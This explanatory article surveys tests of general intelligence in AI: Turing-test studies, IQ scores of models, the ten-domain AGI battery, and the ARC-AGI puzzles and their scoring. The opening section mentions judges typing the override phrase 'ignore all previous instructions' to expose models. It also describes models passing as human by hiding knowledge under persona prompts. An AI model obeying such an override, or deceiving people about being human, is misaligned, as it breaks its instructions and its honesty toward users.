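Technique may matter more than familiarity. Jones and Bergen's most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few judges did this, and it isn't clear whether the tricks worked or whether better judges happened to use them. The researchers leave recruiting experts and letting judges practise with feedback for future work. Feedback might help a lot, since judges who learned they were usually wrong about GPT-4.5 could start picking the other witness.

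Expert judges can also make the test harder for people. Segersven and Henttonen describe a Turing test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or training discipline. Most adults have never climbed and would probably fail that test too. Rapaport observes in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that an expert who probes aggressively is in effect comparing the candidate with an ideally intelligent human. Many ordinary people would not meet that standard.

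Even judges who know the person being imitated can have trouble. In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, one player imitates someone the judge knows, while that person chats naturally. Judges may not ask about private memories. When a language model with access to ten years of one researcher's messages imitated that researcher, the judge picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In 10 other rounds, the model took the researcher's place against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and the judge picked the model as the researcher in 7. Neither result differs clearly from guessing, so this version hasn't separated models from people either.

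### Is it only a test of imitation?

A common objection is that the game measures skill at imitation and judges' beliefs about machines rather than intelligence. Much of the evidence from Jones and Bergen supports this. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Judges were among the most accurate when they took a witness's ignorance as a sign of being human, so a model does better by hiding some of its knowledge. The persona prompt alone, with a few lines about slang and shyness, raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, a gain that is hard to attribute to greater intelligence. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

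Bergen also suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. Newer models seem to need less help. In the Finnish study, the researchers described the experiment to the model, asked it to write the persona prompt itself, and added only the instruction about length.

Defenders of the test reply that Turing wanted the interrogator's questions to cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor". Rapaport recounts that Turing also compared the two-player game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Shieber explains the defenders' view with an analogy in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. It would be silly to say that someone who had chatted in perfect Italian for an hour was only faking fluency, because speaking like that is what fluency is. Likewise, nobody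 could fake competence in every subject through a long interrogation without having most of it.

This is a good defence of the test Turing described, but a weaker one of the games people have actually played, in which judges rarely use their freedom to ask hard questions. Harder questions might not favour the humans, either. If a judge asks about chess openings, contract law and organic chemistry, most adults will soon be stuck, while a current model will stand out only if it answers too well. The judge could identify the model this way, but knowing more than a person doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

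### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A much longer interview would give judges a better chance of finding a real weakness. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules, and long tests of this kind have since found their way into forecasting questions about AGI. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, whom the rules call foils, by text for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. The computer has to meet two conditions:

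- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

If a fourth person took the computer's place and the judges all agreed on the ranking, that person would have to finish in the top two to pass, which half of people would do on average. When judges disagree, median ranks can tie, and ties count in that person's favour. If the judges ranked all four at random, the person would have a 56% chance of meeting the second condition.

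Some people would fail the first condition too. If each judge independently recognized a person as human 66% of the time, as in the two-party test of GPT-4, at least two of three judges would do so in about 73% of cases. Two-hour interviews might well raise that figure. But a candidate must also satisfy the ranking rule, and because that rule compares people with one another, roughly half of people would pass at best. A computer could therefore fail a trial despite doing about as well as a typical person.

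### Ng's remote worker

The computer scientist Andrew Ng would drop the deception. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complains that programs in the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test competition, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool judges, perhaps more than they needed intelligence. In his "Turing-AGI Test", the candidate gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the candidate does not know about in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with continuing feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

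Ng's test keeps the best feature of Turing's game, the judge's freedom to ask anything, and developers can't tune a model to questions that don't exist yet. It also removes the zero-sum scoring, since a machine and a person can both do the job well. However, Ng doesn't say how many jobs the candidate must do, who should judge, or how skilled the human used for comparison must be, so the test isn't yet specified well enough to run.

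The share of people who would pass depends mostly on the job. If the pass mark is the performance of the median worker, half of current workers in that job would pass. Many other adults could probably reach that level in a call centre after some training, but very few could do so in tax accounting or software engineering after a few days. Using several jobs would test generality better and would also make the test harder for people. An adult who could match a skilled worker in 30% of the eligible jobs would pass in all three of a random selection less than 3% of the time. Ng thinks a reasonable definition of AGI is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. No individual meets that definition or OpenAI's.

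## What do IQ tests and batteries of cognitive tests show?

An IQ test fixes the questions and the scoring in advance, whereas the judge in Ng's test may choose any work, so two judges could reach different verdicts on the same machine. The publisher of an IQ test has usually also given it to a large sample of people and set the scale so that the average person scores 100 and about two thirds score between 85 and 115. This tells us how typical humans do before any machine takes the test.

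### Why the tests work for people

People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Someone who is quick at number series probably also has a large vocabulary and a good memory for stories. Psychologists call whatever these tasks have in common the general factor, or *g*. Because of *g*, a person's score on an hour of puzzles partly predicts how they will do at tasks that aren't on the test.

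The correlations come from studies of people and may not hold for machines. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) points out that machines have no natural population for calculating an average or a general factor (*g*). A programmer can build a machine that solves the hard questions on a test and fails the easy ones. Simple programs do well at continuing a series, which is closely tied to *g* in people, but most programs in 2012 failed at reading distorted letters, which probably has little to do with *g*.

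Language models are more alike than machines in general. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies that found many of their abilities improve together as training compute increases. IQ-style scores may therefore help to rank models against one another, but that doesn't make human norms apply to them. For example, nearly everyone with an IQ of 130 can remember what happened two days ago, but a model with the same score may not be able to.

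### A short program with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, gave twelve IQ tests to a program of about 960 lines. It scored above 100 on eight of them, and its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, with an average of about 96. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

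The program could handle only a few kinds of question. It continued series of numbers or letters by checking for common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same amount each time. It also searched a word list for fragments that complete two words, such as "er" in "wat..ror", which gives "water" and "error". For all other kinds, including every picture question, Sanghi and Dowe credited it with the score expected from random guessing. They also retyped most of the questions into a format it could read.

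Although the program had this help, its result shows that an average IQ score is not enough for general intelligence, because the program could only answer IQ questions. A person with the same score could also hold a conversation or follow a recipe.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected that experts could put together a test of IQ questions that most people pass and machines fail. They thought that, like the distorted-text puzzles on websites, it would tell people from programs without necessarily measuring intelligence, and that the experts would have to replace it whenever the programs improved. The same concerns apply to any test that separates models from typical humans.

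### IQ scores of language models

The website TrackingAI gives language models the online puzzle test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 in 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 in 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. The exact score of 150 means little, because only about one person in 2,300 would score that high on the usual scale, and even a sample of 10,000 people would include too few of them to set norms at that level.

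The test is public, so models may have seen its questions in training. GPT-4o scored 95 on it but 64 on TrackingAI's harder, private test. Harder questions alone should not lower an IQ score, because the score depends on how people do on the same questions. Either GPT-4o had an advantage on the public test or the norms of the two tests don't match.

In May 2026, a site called AI IQ published estimated IQs for more than 50 models. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reports that some users found the charts helpful, while researchers and commentators called the approach misleading. The critics have a good case if readers interpret the numbers as they would a person's IQ. But the Mensa results show that this kind of puzzle no longer separates the best models from typical humans, who score about 100.

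### The ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*

Because these correlations are missing, one option is to test each ability directly instead of inferring it from a few puzzles. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors did this in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

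Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built up by analysing which test scores go together in people. The theory has three levels. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities are at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one standard version. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include the psychologist behind that version, Kevin McGrew, left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and rearranged the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each:

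| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
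| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number 48 hours later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Close all the tabs in a browser window quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

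GPT-5 got none of the 2 points for visual reasoning, but it may still be good at some of the skills tested. A model earns those points only if it is proficient at all of them, including reading clocks and mentally rotating shapes. GPT-5 also got none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up answers. One question in that test is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

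The largest gap is in long-term memory storage, where neither model scored a point. The examiner tells the system a story, teaches it a cipher or introduces some people, and then asks about them in a new session after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. The system may not use external tools. Most adults could give the gist of a short story two days later, so this domain separated GPT-5 from typical humans under these conditions in 2025. Whether it still separates current models from typical humans depends on whether their harnesses are allowed to store notes.

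A search found no scores for models released in 2026. In August the project's website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the 2025 scores. The 57% is therefore weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also leave the battery partly unspecified. They describe kinds of task and let examiners choose suitable tests, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact questions. They accept that different examiners may get different totals.

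### How many adults would score 100%?

If abilities in the ten domains were independent, about one adult in a thousand would reach the median in all of them. If the abilities were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, about one in 11 would.

To see where the 1 in 11 comes from, imagine that each person draws eleven random numbers from the same bell curve. Ten are talents, one for each domain, and the eleventh is a general handicap. The person's score in a domain is the talent minus the handicap. The shared handicap accounts for half of the variation in each score, so every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. A person scores above the median in a domain whenever their talent there exceeds their handicap, so they pass all ten domains exactly when the handicap is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so this happens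 1 time in 11.

About ten in eleven people would therefore fail a test on which half of people pass each part. The actual battery is much harder, because many of its pass marks are well above the median adult:

- **Reasoning.** Full marks for finding rules require a score at or above the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, a well-known puzzle test.
- **Science.** Full marks require the top grade in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for university credit. About 20% or fewer of those who take such an exam get the top grade.
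- **Mathematics.** Full marks require competition algebra and geometry, university probability and calculus with several variables.
- **Memory.** One task is to recall a list of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours, with at least 90% of them right.
- **Images.** The candidate has to produce pictures and a short video, for example of a grizzly bear catching a fish.

The speed tests alone would keep most people from a full score. There are ten, and full marks for speed require at least the average score of a well-educated adult on every one. If the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.5, only about 1 in 11 well-educated adults would get full marks for speed.

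Probably very few adults, and perhaps none, would score 100%. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that this score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the dimensions tested, not just someone with a college degree. That is a much higher standard than their short definition suggests.

*A Definition of AGI* gives no human scores for the whole battery, so we don't know whether a typical adult would beat GPT-5's 57%. An adult who has good common sense and remembers school mathematics, but has no calculus or exam-level general knowledge, might get 5 points for mathematics and 4 for general knowledge. GPT-5 got 19 of the 20 points in these two domains. The adult would probably outscore GPT-5 by many points on memory, vision and hearing.

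### Would a person with amnesia pass?

After a brain injury, an accountant might talk, reason and calculate as well as before but be unable to form lasting memories. She would get no points for long-term memory storage, so her total could not exceed 90%.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an AI with this profile as "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", despite its high total score. The comparison is apt, since the accountant would struggle to keep her job without help. But few people would say she had stopped being generally intelligent. If she hasn't, general intelligence doesn't require storing new long-term memories, and a model that scores zero in this domain could still be generally intelligent.

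The accountant built up her knowledge over decades of ordinary learning, which a model never did, but this difference concerns how she became intelligent, not what she can do now. An objection based on this difference requires a definition that depends on a system's history, and the ten-domain battery doesn't have one.

A person blind from birth would also lose the 10 points for visual processing and another 4 for visual working memory, but few people would take this as evidence against their general intelligence.

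### Should a strong domain make up for a weak one?

The total is a simple average, so ten points for mathematics can cancel out a zero for memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain and that the score should punish gaps. The proposed measure uses a family of averages:

AGI_p = (average of s^p over the ten domains)^(1/p)

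Here s is the score in one domain, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, AGI_p is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores count more. For two domains with scores of 90 and 10, AGI_p is 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean) and 18 at p = −1. Fourati averages AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

On this measure GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. GPT-5's score falls so far from its original total of 57% mainly because it got zero for memory storage. (The calculation starts from 58% rather than 57%.)

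However, the 24% figure depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the result zero for every p of 0 or below, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. If the floor were 1% of full marks instead, GPT-5 would get about 36%. A few dozen questions are too few to distinguish a memory score of one millionth from one of 1%, yet the result depends heavily on which one is used as the floor.

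The measure would also cut the accountant's score from 90% to about 38%, even if she had perfect scores in the other nine domains. It may be a reasonable guide to how badly one weakness could hold a system back at work, but 38% seems far too low as a measure of her intelligence.

### Is the battery tied to human minds?

Another objection is that the ten domains describe how human abilities are organized, and a machine might be just as capable with a different organization. Where a person has to remember a new phone number, a machine could save it in a file and look it up two days later, and it isn't obvious why using the file should disqualify it. An examiner who blocks access to the file may be testing only part of the system.

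It is also hard to say which aids should count as part of the system. Hendrycks and his co-authors tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it reason at length before some answers. Written reasoning uses a model's skill with language to make up for weak reasoning without it, much as a file makes up for weak memory, yet they allowed written reasoning and barred external tools on the memory tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related criticism that CHC theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves the weights, the memory conditions and the way of combining the scores to the people who apply it.

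Hendrycks and his co-authors give several reasons for their choices:

- **Why human abilities?** People are the only existing example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent more than a century working out how to test them.
- **Why equal weights?** Reasoning puzzles predict people's other abilities well, but this may not be true of AI systems. Equal weights reflect uncertainty about which abilities matter most, and the paper grants that other weights could be reasonable.
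- **Why no outside tools for memory?** Developers get around poor memory by giving a model very long inputs or a search tool. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they are costly and break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

The argument about memory would be convincing if the workarounds do break down. An examiner could check this by allowing the files and extending the task to several weeks. Failure would show the weakness directly, but a system that succeeded would have shown that it can do without the human kind of memory, at least for that task.

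Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. This is good advice because GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't show that it scored zero for memory and full marks for mathematics.

### Google DeepMind's plan for a human baseline

Burnell and colleagues test the whole system with its built-in tools, which would avoid having to decide which parts to switch off. They also criticize earlier proposals, including the CHC-based one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

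The protocol has three stages. First, the system attempts many tasks for each cognitive faculty. The tasks are kept private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. Second, a large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks. Third, the researchers calculate what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

This would put people and machines on the same scale, which the CHC-based battery does only in places. It would also replace the assumed correlation of 0.5 with real data. If the same people took all the tasks, researchers could count how many reach the median on all ten faculties.

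The count would help readers interpret the results. A system above the median on every faculty can match at least half of the sample, as Burnell and colleagues write, but only on each faculty taken separately. In the bell-curve example, a system exactly at the median on all ten faculties would match only about 1 person in 11 on all of them at once, because most people are above the median on at least one. Only about 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, so a system that was would have an unusually even profile by human standards.

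So far this is only a plan, and the profiles in the March 2026 paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues judge that there are too few tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google DeepMind launched a public competition the same month to find better tests.

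## How do tests of learning from a few examples work?

Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests for some abilities, including learning. ARC Prize points out that developers can increase a model's skill at a task by adding training data, so a test of learning needs tasks that are new to the test-taker. The best-known examples are the ARC-AGI puzzles and games, but researchers were using games to study learning before ARC-AGI.

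### Earlier tests with games

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Brenden Lake and colleagues (2017) showed how quickly people learn using Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A professional player with about two hours of practice scored far higher than DeepMind's game-playing program DQN, which had trained for about 924 hours on each Atari game. Lake and colleagues added that someone who knows the game can immediately switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while DQN would have to train again.

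People use prior knowledge when they learn a new task. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple video game so that its ladders, keys and spikes were no longer recognizable. The rules stayed the same, but people took many times as long to finish. Much of their usual speed had come from what they already knew, so a fair test of learning has to account for prior knowledge.

Programmers have also held competitions in which the games were secret, so nobody could write a strategy for each one in advance. In the General Game Playing contest, which began in 2005, programs received the rules of a game only shortly before they had to play it. A later series, General Video Game AI, used simple video games that were also kept secret.

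### Games made for people

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing machines on all the games that people might design for one another. They argue that games are small versions of real activities and together draw on nearly every human skill. This range of games is much narrower than Legg and Hutter's set of all computable environments, because people wouldn't enjoy most of those environments. It also favours humans, because a game that people can't learn won't become popular.

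For a first version, the researchers chose 100 popular games from about 7,500 in the Apple and Steam stores, keeping only those that would work as short keyboard games. A language model wrote a simple copy of each, and the researchers played the copies and had the model fix the faults. They then recruited 106 people online, who each played ten games for two minutes each. Seven models from 2025 also played, and the software paused the game after every second of play to give them time to generate their next moves.

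The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. That figure is a geometric mean, so very low scores pull it down sharply. A model that equalled the median person on 65 games and scored close to zero on the other 35 would get only about 20%. But the models were also well behind on most of the games where they made progress, usually scoring 10% to 30% of the human median. Slow reactions don't seem to explain this, since the models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games. The test therefore separated the models of 2025 from typical players on most of the games, though later models may do much better.

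Some new tests do without pictures altogether. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, consists of 70 text games in which the player sees only short strings of characters and must discover both the rules and the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, follow an agent through one of them, in which a hidden rule accepts some strings and rejects others:

1. The game accepted "a", so the agent guessed that a string must end in "a".
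2. The game rejected "ba", so the agent guessed that a string must start and end with "a".
3. The game accepted "ac", so the agent guessed that a string must contain more a's than b's.

Three further strings agreed with the last guess. After twelve trial strings in all, the agent classified eight new ones without a mistake.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The test taker sees a few demonstrations, often two or three, each with an input grid and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The test taker then has to produce the output for a new input grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. People see the grids as coloured pictures, while models usually receive them as rows of numbers that stand for the colours.

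Here is an invented puzzle in the same format. In the first demonstration, the input is a black grid with one green cell in the top left corner and two grey shapes, one with six cells on the left and one with two cells on the right. In the output, the six-cell shape has turned green and nothing else has changed. Several rules would explain this. The shape that turns green could always be the one on the left, the one nearest the corner, or the larger one.

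In the second demonstration, the corner cell is red. A three-cell shape is on the left and a five-cell shape is on the right, and this time the right one turns red. So position can't determine which shape changes colour, and the new colour must come from the corner cell. The larger shape seems to take on the corner cell's colour.

The test grid has a yellow corner cell and three grey shapes, of two, five and eight cells. Most people would probably turn only the largest shape yellow. But the rule "colour every shape except the smallest" also fits both demonstrations, and it would turn both the five-cell and eight-cell shapes yellow. A test-taker with two attempts could try both answers. A careful designer would add a third demonstration, with three shapes, to show which rule is right.

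ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but uses harder rules. The taker may have to apply several rules in sequence or treat a shape as a symbol. In a harder version of the invented puzzle, the colour of the corner cell might determine whether the largest shape rotates, moves or disappears. The taker gets two attempts at each test grid. About two thirds of the puzzles have one test grid and the rest have two to four, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. ARC Prize (2025) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two people within the allowed attempts.

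### Why the test sets are hidden

A model could memorize the answers to public puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 therefore has 240 hidden puzzles as well as 1,120 public ones, according to eWeek. The foundation uses half of the hidden puzzles to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so those puzzles could leak. It guards the other half more tightly and uses them for its competition.

Keeping puzzles secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. The model has then practised on puzzles close to the hidden ones before it is tested. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes this happened with both puzzle series, whether or not the developers intended it.

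For its third series, the foundation published only 25 games and hid 110. It made the hidden games harder and gave them mostly different rules, so that practice on the public ones would help less. It also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

### Core knowledge

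All three series follow Chollet's rule that a taker should need only the knowledge people are born with or nearly so. Psychologists call this core knowledge, an idea that comes from Elizabeth Spelke. For the games, the foundation lists four kinds:

- **Objects** hold together and persist, and they can move, collide or hide one another.
- **Geometry** covers symmetry, rotation, holes, and the difference between inside and outside.
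- **Physics** covers intuitive ideas such as gravity, momentum and bouncing.
- **Agents** are things that act on purpose and pursue goals.

The designers may not use letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize argues that a test in written English would be unfair to people who don't know English and to machines that haven't trained on a great deal of text. The rule also takes away a language model's biggest advantage, which is that it has trained on so much text. That is reasonable in a test of learning, but the tasks the rule allows are visual, and adults have had decades of practice at seeing.

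Adults also know a lot about video games. The designers can ban pictures of keys, but they can't stop a player from recognizing the idea of a key and a door. Dubey and colleagues' experiment suggests this sort of knowledge can make a big difference.

### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 sees

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026, with 135 games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. Players have to find the evidence themselves, whereas the puzzle series provided all of it at the start. The foundation wants to test how well players explore, work out the rules, decide what to aim for, and plan how to get there.

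The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. ARC Prize lists seven possible moves: four direction keys, a key for actions such as picking something up or rotating it, a click on any cell, and undo. Many games use only some of these. The player can also restart a level. Nothing happens until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

Each game has at least six levels, and each level builds on the ones before it. The first is deliberately easy and works as a tutorial. To keep players from winning later levels by luck, the designers aimed for random key presses to win a level at most once in 10,000 tries. First levels are exempt from this limit, and in one game, ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

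### One game from start to finish

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes ls20 as a game about carrying a symbol across a map to a matching object. A new player doesn't know this and has to work it out by playing. The same is true of another preview game, whose start screen tells people only that they "need to play the game to discover controls, rules, and goal".

On a first attempt, the player might press the direction keys and find that they move something around the map and that every move uses up energy. She heads for what looks like an exit, but nothing happens when she gets there. On the way back she crosses another object, and the symbol she is carrying changes. After a few more tries, her symbol matches the one at the exit. When she returns there, the next level appears, which is the only sign that she has done the right thing.

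The later levels add complications:

- **Level 2** adds stations that refill her energy, but each works only once. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that assumed it could reuse them. It carried on with its plan for 42 moves after the first sign that this was wrong, and ran out of energy.
- **Level 3** adds colour, so the symbol must match in colour as well as shape. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives this as an example of how the games add new elements while keeping the old ones.
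- **Level 5** has a moving object that rotates the symbol, so she has to meet it at the right moment. In one solution, the player steps down and back up just to let it come closer.

She uses some of her moves to find out how the game works and the rest to carry out a plan. If she had already known the rules, she would have needed only the moves that carry out the plan. Her total number of moves is therefore a rough measure of how much experience she needed to learn the game, which is close to E in Chollet's formula.

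### How the scoring works

The score compares the player's number of moves with a human baseline. For each completed level:

Level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here **h** is the baseline number of moves and **a** is the number the player took. If the baseline is 10 moves, a player who takes 10 scores 100%, one who takes 20 scores 25%, and one who takes 100 scores 1%. Without the square, the player who took 20 moves would get 50%, which the foundation considered too generous. In official tests, the foundation stops a model after about five times the human median number of moves, so the lowest possible score for completing a level is about 4%.

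The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because the later levels show better whether the player has understood the game. Levels that the player doesn't complete count as zero. Here is an invented example with six levels, whose weights add up to 21:

| Level (and weight) | Baseline moves | Player's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
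|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 115% (144% before the cap) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 60 | 120 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 6 | 80 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **9.51** |

The player's game score is 9.51/21, or about 45%. A player who completes only the first five levels can't score more than 15/21, or about 71%, however quickly they finish them. The final test score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

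The foundation scores each level separately because the levels differ widely in length. In one game, level 6 takes about ten times as many moves as level 1. If the score depended on the total number of moves, a player could waste many moves on level 1 with hardly any effect on the score.

### The changes of April 2026

On April 14, 2026, three weeks after the launch, the foundation changed two scoring rules. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons.

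The first change was to replace the old baseline, the second-best result among about ten people who tried the game, with the median result among those who completed the level. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the best players, so the old baseline partly measured luck. Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 40 moves. The old baseline would be 10 moves and the new one 14. A model that takes 20 moves would score 25% under the old rule and 49% under the new one. If an even number of people complete a level, the baseline is the slower of the two middle results.

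The second change raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one could not reach 100% for the game. Now a good result on one level can make up for a poor result on another. (The formula in the foundation's report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text of the report and the ARC Prize scoring rules both give 115%.)

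Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. But with the higher cap, a model can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, contrary to what ARC Prize says. A player earns the full 115% on a level by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline. In a six-level game, someone who does this on the other five levels can take far more moves than the baseline on level 2 and still score 100%.

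### Is the scoring fair?

The scoring penalizes extra moves steeply, so a model can complete many levels and still score low. A model that completed every level of every game with three times the baseline number of moves would score only 11%. The forum user momom2 argues that the scoring guarantees high scores for humans, punishes anything below them and is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a machine matches the best human. The last complaint is too strong, especially since the baseline became the median, because a model that takes 20% more moves than the baseline still gets 69% for the level.

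The complaint about human scores is stronger. When the foundation announced that humans score 100%, it meant that people had solved every game, but the model scores it published alongside that figure measured efficiency. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that the two figures were not on the same scale. The baseline also leaves out everyone who gave up. If ten people try a level and four complete it, the third-fastest of the four sets the baseline, even though the median person failed. A model can therefore fall short of the baseline and still do better than most of the people who tried.

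The scoring favours machines in one respect, because counting moves measures how much experience a player needed but not how much thinking went into using it. Zeng and colleagues' agent writes a program that imitates the game, tries out thousands of possible moves inside it, and then plays only the best plan it has found. People can think ahead too, but they can't search nearly as many possibilities, and the foundation's testers asked them to stop after about 20 minutes per game.

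The games also cover only some kinds of learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that every game has a fixed goal and is deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Someone learning to calm a crying baby or run a market stall can't count on a fixed goal or consistent results.

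## How well do ordinary people do on the ARC-AGI puzzles and games?

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 likewise lists a "Human Panel" at 100%, and Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reproduces that row with the comment that at least two people out of about 400 solved each puzzle. Both are panel scores, and the averages for individuals are much lower:

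| Test | People taken together | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation puzzles | 98.8% (at least one of about ten people solved the puzzle) | 64% of puzzles on average |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 100% (at least two people solved the puzzle) | About 53% of puzzles on average |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 100% (at least two people completed the game) | 42% of attempts ended with every level complete |

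### ARC-AGI-1: online workers and two strong testers

The best data on the first series come from LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most participants got five random puzzles from either the 400 training puzzles or the 400 public evaluation puzzles, which are harder. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after every attempt whether it was right. They were paid $10, with a possible $1 bonus. On average, participants solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles.

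People got 47.8% of the evaluation puzzles right on the first attempt, 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. ARC Prize gives models two attempts, so 60.2% is the fairer figure to compare them with.

Individuals also varied a great deal. About 34% of participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and about 17% solved none. A quarter of the evaluation group quit before the end. Counting their remaining puzzles as failures would lower the average from 64.2% to 55.9%, and counting them as solved would raise it to 68.9%.

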